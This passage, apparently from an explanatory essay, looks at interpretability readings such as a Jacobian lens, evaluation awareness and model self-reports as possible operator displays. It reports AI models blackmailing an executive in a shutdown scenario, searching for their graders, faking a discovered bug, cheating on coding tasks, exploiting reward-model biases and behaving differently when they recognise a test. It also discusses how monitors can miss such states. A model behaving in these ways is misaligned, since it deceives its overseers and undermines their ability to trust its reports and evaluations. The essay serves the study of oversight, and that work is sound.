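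2. Average the matrices over 1,000 texts. This leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model say something and removes effects peculiar to one text.
3. Multiply a new activation by the average matrix, then apply the model's own last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top ones.

In symbols, the third step is

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

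h is the activation and J is the average matrix. The function norm rescales the result, W converts it into a number for each token, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities.

The top words are those the activation tends to make the model say now or later, even if it never says them in the current conversation. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 in its head. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The copied sentence contained none of these words.

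The researchers also tested whether what the lens reads affects what the model says. They told the model to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby. For various concepts, they then split the full representation into a part they could build from a few of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a typical concept's representation. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

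What a model can report about a concept therefore depends mostly on a small part of its representation of that concept. This part is useful for a display because it is linked to words. The rest can also affect behaviour, but the lens largely misses it.

### Recognising a test

A model's internal representation of whether it is being tested is the part of its internal state that most resembles a mode. The model can respond differently to the same request depending on that representation, but no designer planned this difference, and no label on the screen shows which state the model is in.

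Some models mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk partly about joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that one experimental OpenAI model did this in 2 percent of cases early in a training run and 20.6 percent late in the same run. The later version also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. Hobbhahn thinks that training the model's capabilities caused the increase in mentions. In OpenAI's o3, training meant to improve the model's conduct at least doubled the rate.

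To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Removing passages about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting them reduced it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, also write that such recognition has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Like a pilot who has seen the autothrottle only above 64 knots, a deployer who reads good test results may know only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

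However, a model that mentions a test in its written reasoning in 20 percent of cases may also have recognised one in some of the other 80 percent without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this unwritten recognition in the model's activations. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job as an email assistant, in which it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

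They then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments.

| | Normal activations | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The increase in blackmail suggests that recognising the test had helped to prevent it. The model still declined in 93 percent of runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong, so recognition was not the only reason for its restraint. Removing 28 directions may also have disturbed the model's reasoning in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how it would behave if it believed the situation was real.

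A model can also mistake real systems for a test, as some of Anthropic's models did in the misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

### Asking the model about its settings

An operator can't read activations in a chat window and may ask the model about itself instead. For some questions, the model is the wrong source even when a correct answer exists. For example, the software stores the value of the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, but the model has no direct access to it.

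In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer. They do not claim the method is reliable, and in other attempts the model judged its temperature wrongly.

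Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone who read the sentence could make the same guess. They compare the model to a patient who learns from a thermometer that he has a fever. The four models they tested nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, regardless of the actual setting. The models did no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's.

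Song and colleagues count a model as introspecting only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. This definition is more useful to an operator, who gains nothing from a self-report if an outsider can do equally well. An operator who wants to know the temperature, for example, is better off checking the setting than asking the model.

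Models can also give the wrong name or maker for themselves. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists several kinds of confusion, such as a model giving the wrong version or company, or claiming another model's abilities. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked is therefore useful only if the software supplies the name. A label next to the answer, like the one in Anthropic's apps, doesn't depend on what the model has learned about itself.

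### Asking the model about its internal state

No setting gives the answer to a question about a model's activations. A model can easily produce a made-up answer, because its training data contains many descriptions of how people think. In an exchange with Comșa and Shanahan, Gemini wrote a poem and then produced the claim that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not have done.

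In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) checked Claude's self-reports against an internal state he had created. To obtain the direction for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might have inserted a thought, added the direction to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly.

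Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an inserted thought, it never claimed to detect one. The same directions did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they had not made it more agreeable.

Only a positive answer is therefore informative in this test. If half of all trials contained an inserted thought and every failure was a "no", a "no" would still leave a 44 percent chance that a thought had been inserted. In one trial with the direction for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but showed the direction's influence by adding that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

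These results also depend on the question and the version of the model. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it appeared to recognise the inserted word in only 2 of 50 answers. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests often reported inserted thoughts when there were none. An operator who received such a model in an update might wrongly trust its answers because the previous model had given no false alarms.

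Later researchers disagree about what the successful reports mean. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that models detect that something is unusual without recognising that someone has altered their activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's hidden activations while leaving the visible text unchanged, and found internal components that affect whether the model reports a change and what location it gives. Both findings can be right, since these components might respond to anything unusual. An operator who received only a general report of something unusual would not know what had changed.

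A model can also fail to report a state that clearly affects it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers inserted a "pain" state into language models. The state changed the models' behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it in the activations where the answer formed. They could train a model to name the state without error, but without such training, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

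Models do somewhat better at predicting their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to say what they would do in hypothetical situations. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour, but only in simple tasks with short answers. Song and two colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes more generally that accurate answers alone often can't establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence of the internal process that produced the answers.

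Many agents display their reasoning while they work, and an operator may take this for a view of their internal state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states mixed. It describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer. The models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning. An operator can therefore learn something from an agent's statement that it suspects a test, but the absence of such a statement is weak evidence that the agent suspects nothing.

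### Could activation readings serve as a mode display?

Readings from a model's activations can reveal things that the model leaves out when asked. In an internal Claude Code session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a flaw in a program and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The Jacobian lens gave "panic" when the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. A programmer who saw the "fake" reading would have had reason to check the reported flaw.

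The researchers selected this audit for study, so it doesn't show how often the lens would help. They also tested the lens on two models deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which hardly ever appeared for a normal model. The other had a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even for a simple multiplication. The older logit lens, which doesn't correct for changes between layers, showed neither word for this model.

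The readings also take little computation, since the lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer once the matrix is available. Steering and removal experiments have shown that some of these directions affect behaviour, so the readings are more than a coincidence.

A mode display also has to be right almost all the time, and there is much weaker evidence that a readout of a model's internal state can be. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score for test recognition from the words "fictional" and "simulation", and compared it with another method, which turns activations into written descriptions and checks whether these mention a test. The other method flagged 198 of some 94,000 points in test conversations with Opus 4.6. On a sample that included all 198, the new score had an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a randomly chosen flagged point scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one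 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

That is respectable for a score based on two words, which the researchers present only as a proof of concept. But it would make a poor warning light because flagged points are so rare. An AUC of this size is consistent with a threshold that catches 80 percent of flagged points and sets off false alarms at 25 percent of the others. Over all 94,000 points, that would produce about 158 correct alarms and 23,450 false ones, so more than 99 percent of the alarms would be false. Operators would soon ignore the light, as nurses learn to ignore heart monitor alarms. The true error rate is also unknown, because the score was compared with another imperfect reading.

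Some false alarms would occur because a word matches the topic of conversation. For example, "fictional" can appear in the lens because the user is discussing a novel. Of 16 types of test, 12 had higher average scores than real Claude Code sessions, but only 10 had higher average scores than real conversations in Anthropic's chat app. A threshold that suits programmers might therefore be wrong for other users.

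The display might also leave out the state that matters. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a story set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about the tense. The model had used the information without representing it in a form the lens can detect. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. The lens also works best for concepts with single-token names, and the researchers cannot interpret some of its readings. They regard it as a useful addition to other methods of checking a model and do not claim that monitoring it is sufficient.

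When a manufacturer updates an autopilot's software, engineers can check whether the word "HOLD" still stands for the same rules. After a model is trained further, the same direction in its internal state may no longer stand for the same concept. Wang and colleagues could use one dictionary of latents before and after fine-tuning because the fine-tuning was brief, and they expect that longer training might require other tools. Developers would therefore have to check the display again after each update.

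A weaker reading after an update would be hard to interpret even if the direction still meant the same thing. In the model that cheated on programming tasks, safety training reduced the number of deception-related words in the lens but did not remove them, and some of the misbehaviour remained. Hobbhahn worries that any method of reducing test recognition might only make it less visible. If developers trained a model until a warning light stayed dark, they would have the same problem as with the relief valve light at Three Mile Island, because a dark light could mean either that the state was gone or that the light no longer detected it.

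Displaying a model's internal state requires access to its activations. A deployer that runs the model on its own computers can read them, but one that uses a model through an AI company's service usually receives only text. The company would then have to provide the readings, and the operator would have to trust the company's choice of concepts and thresholds.

Developers can already use such readings to select conversations for human review, where a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time and the other checks remain in place if a case is missed. A programmer who must be sure that an agent won't delete files needs a block in the software, which works the same way regardless of the model's activations. The programmer can't use the block to determine whether a flaw that the agent reports is real, but a reading of "fake" would be a reason to test the reported flaw.
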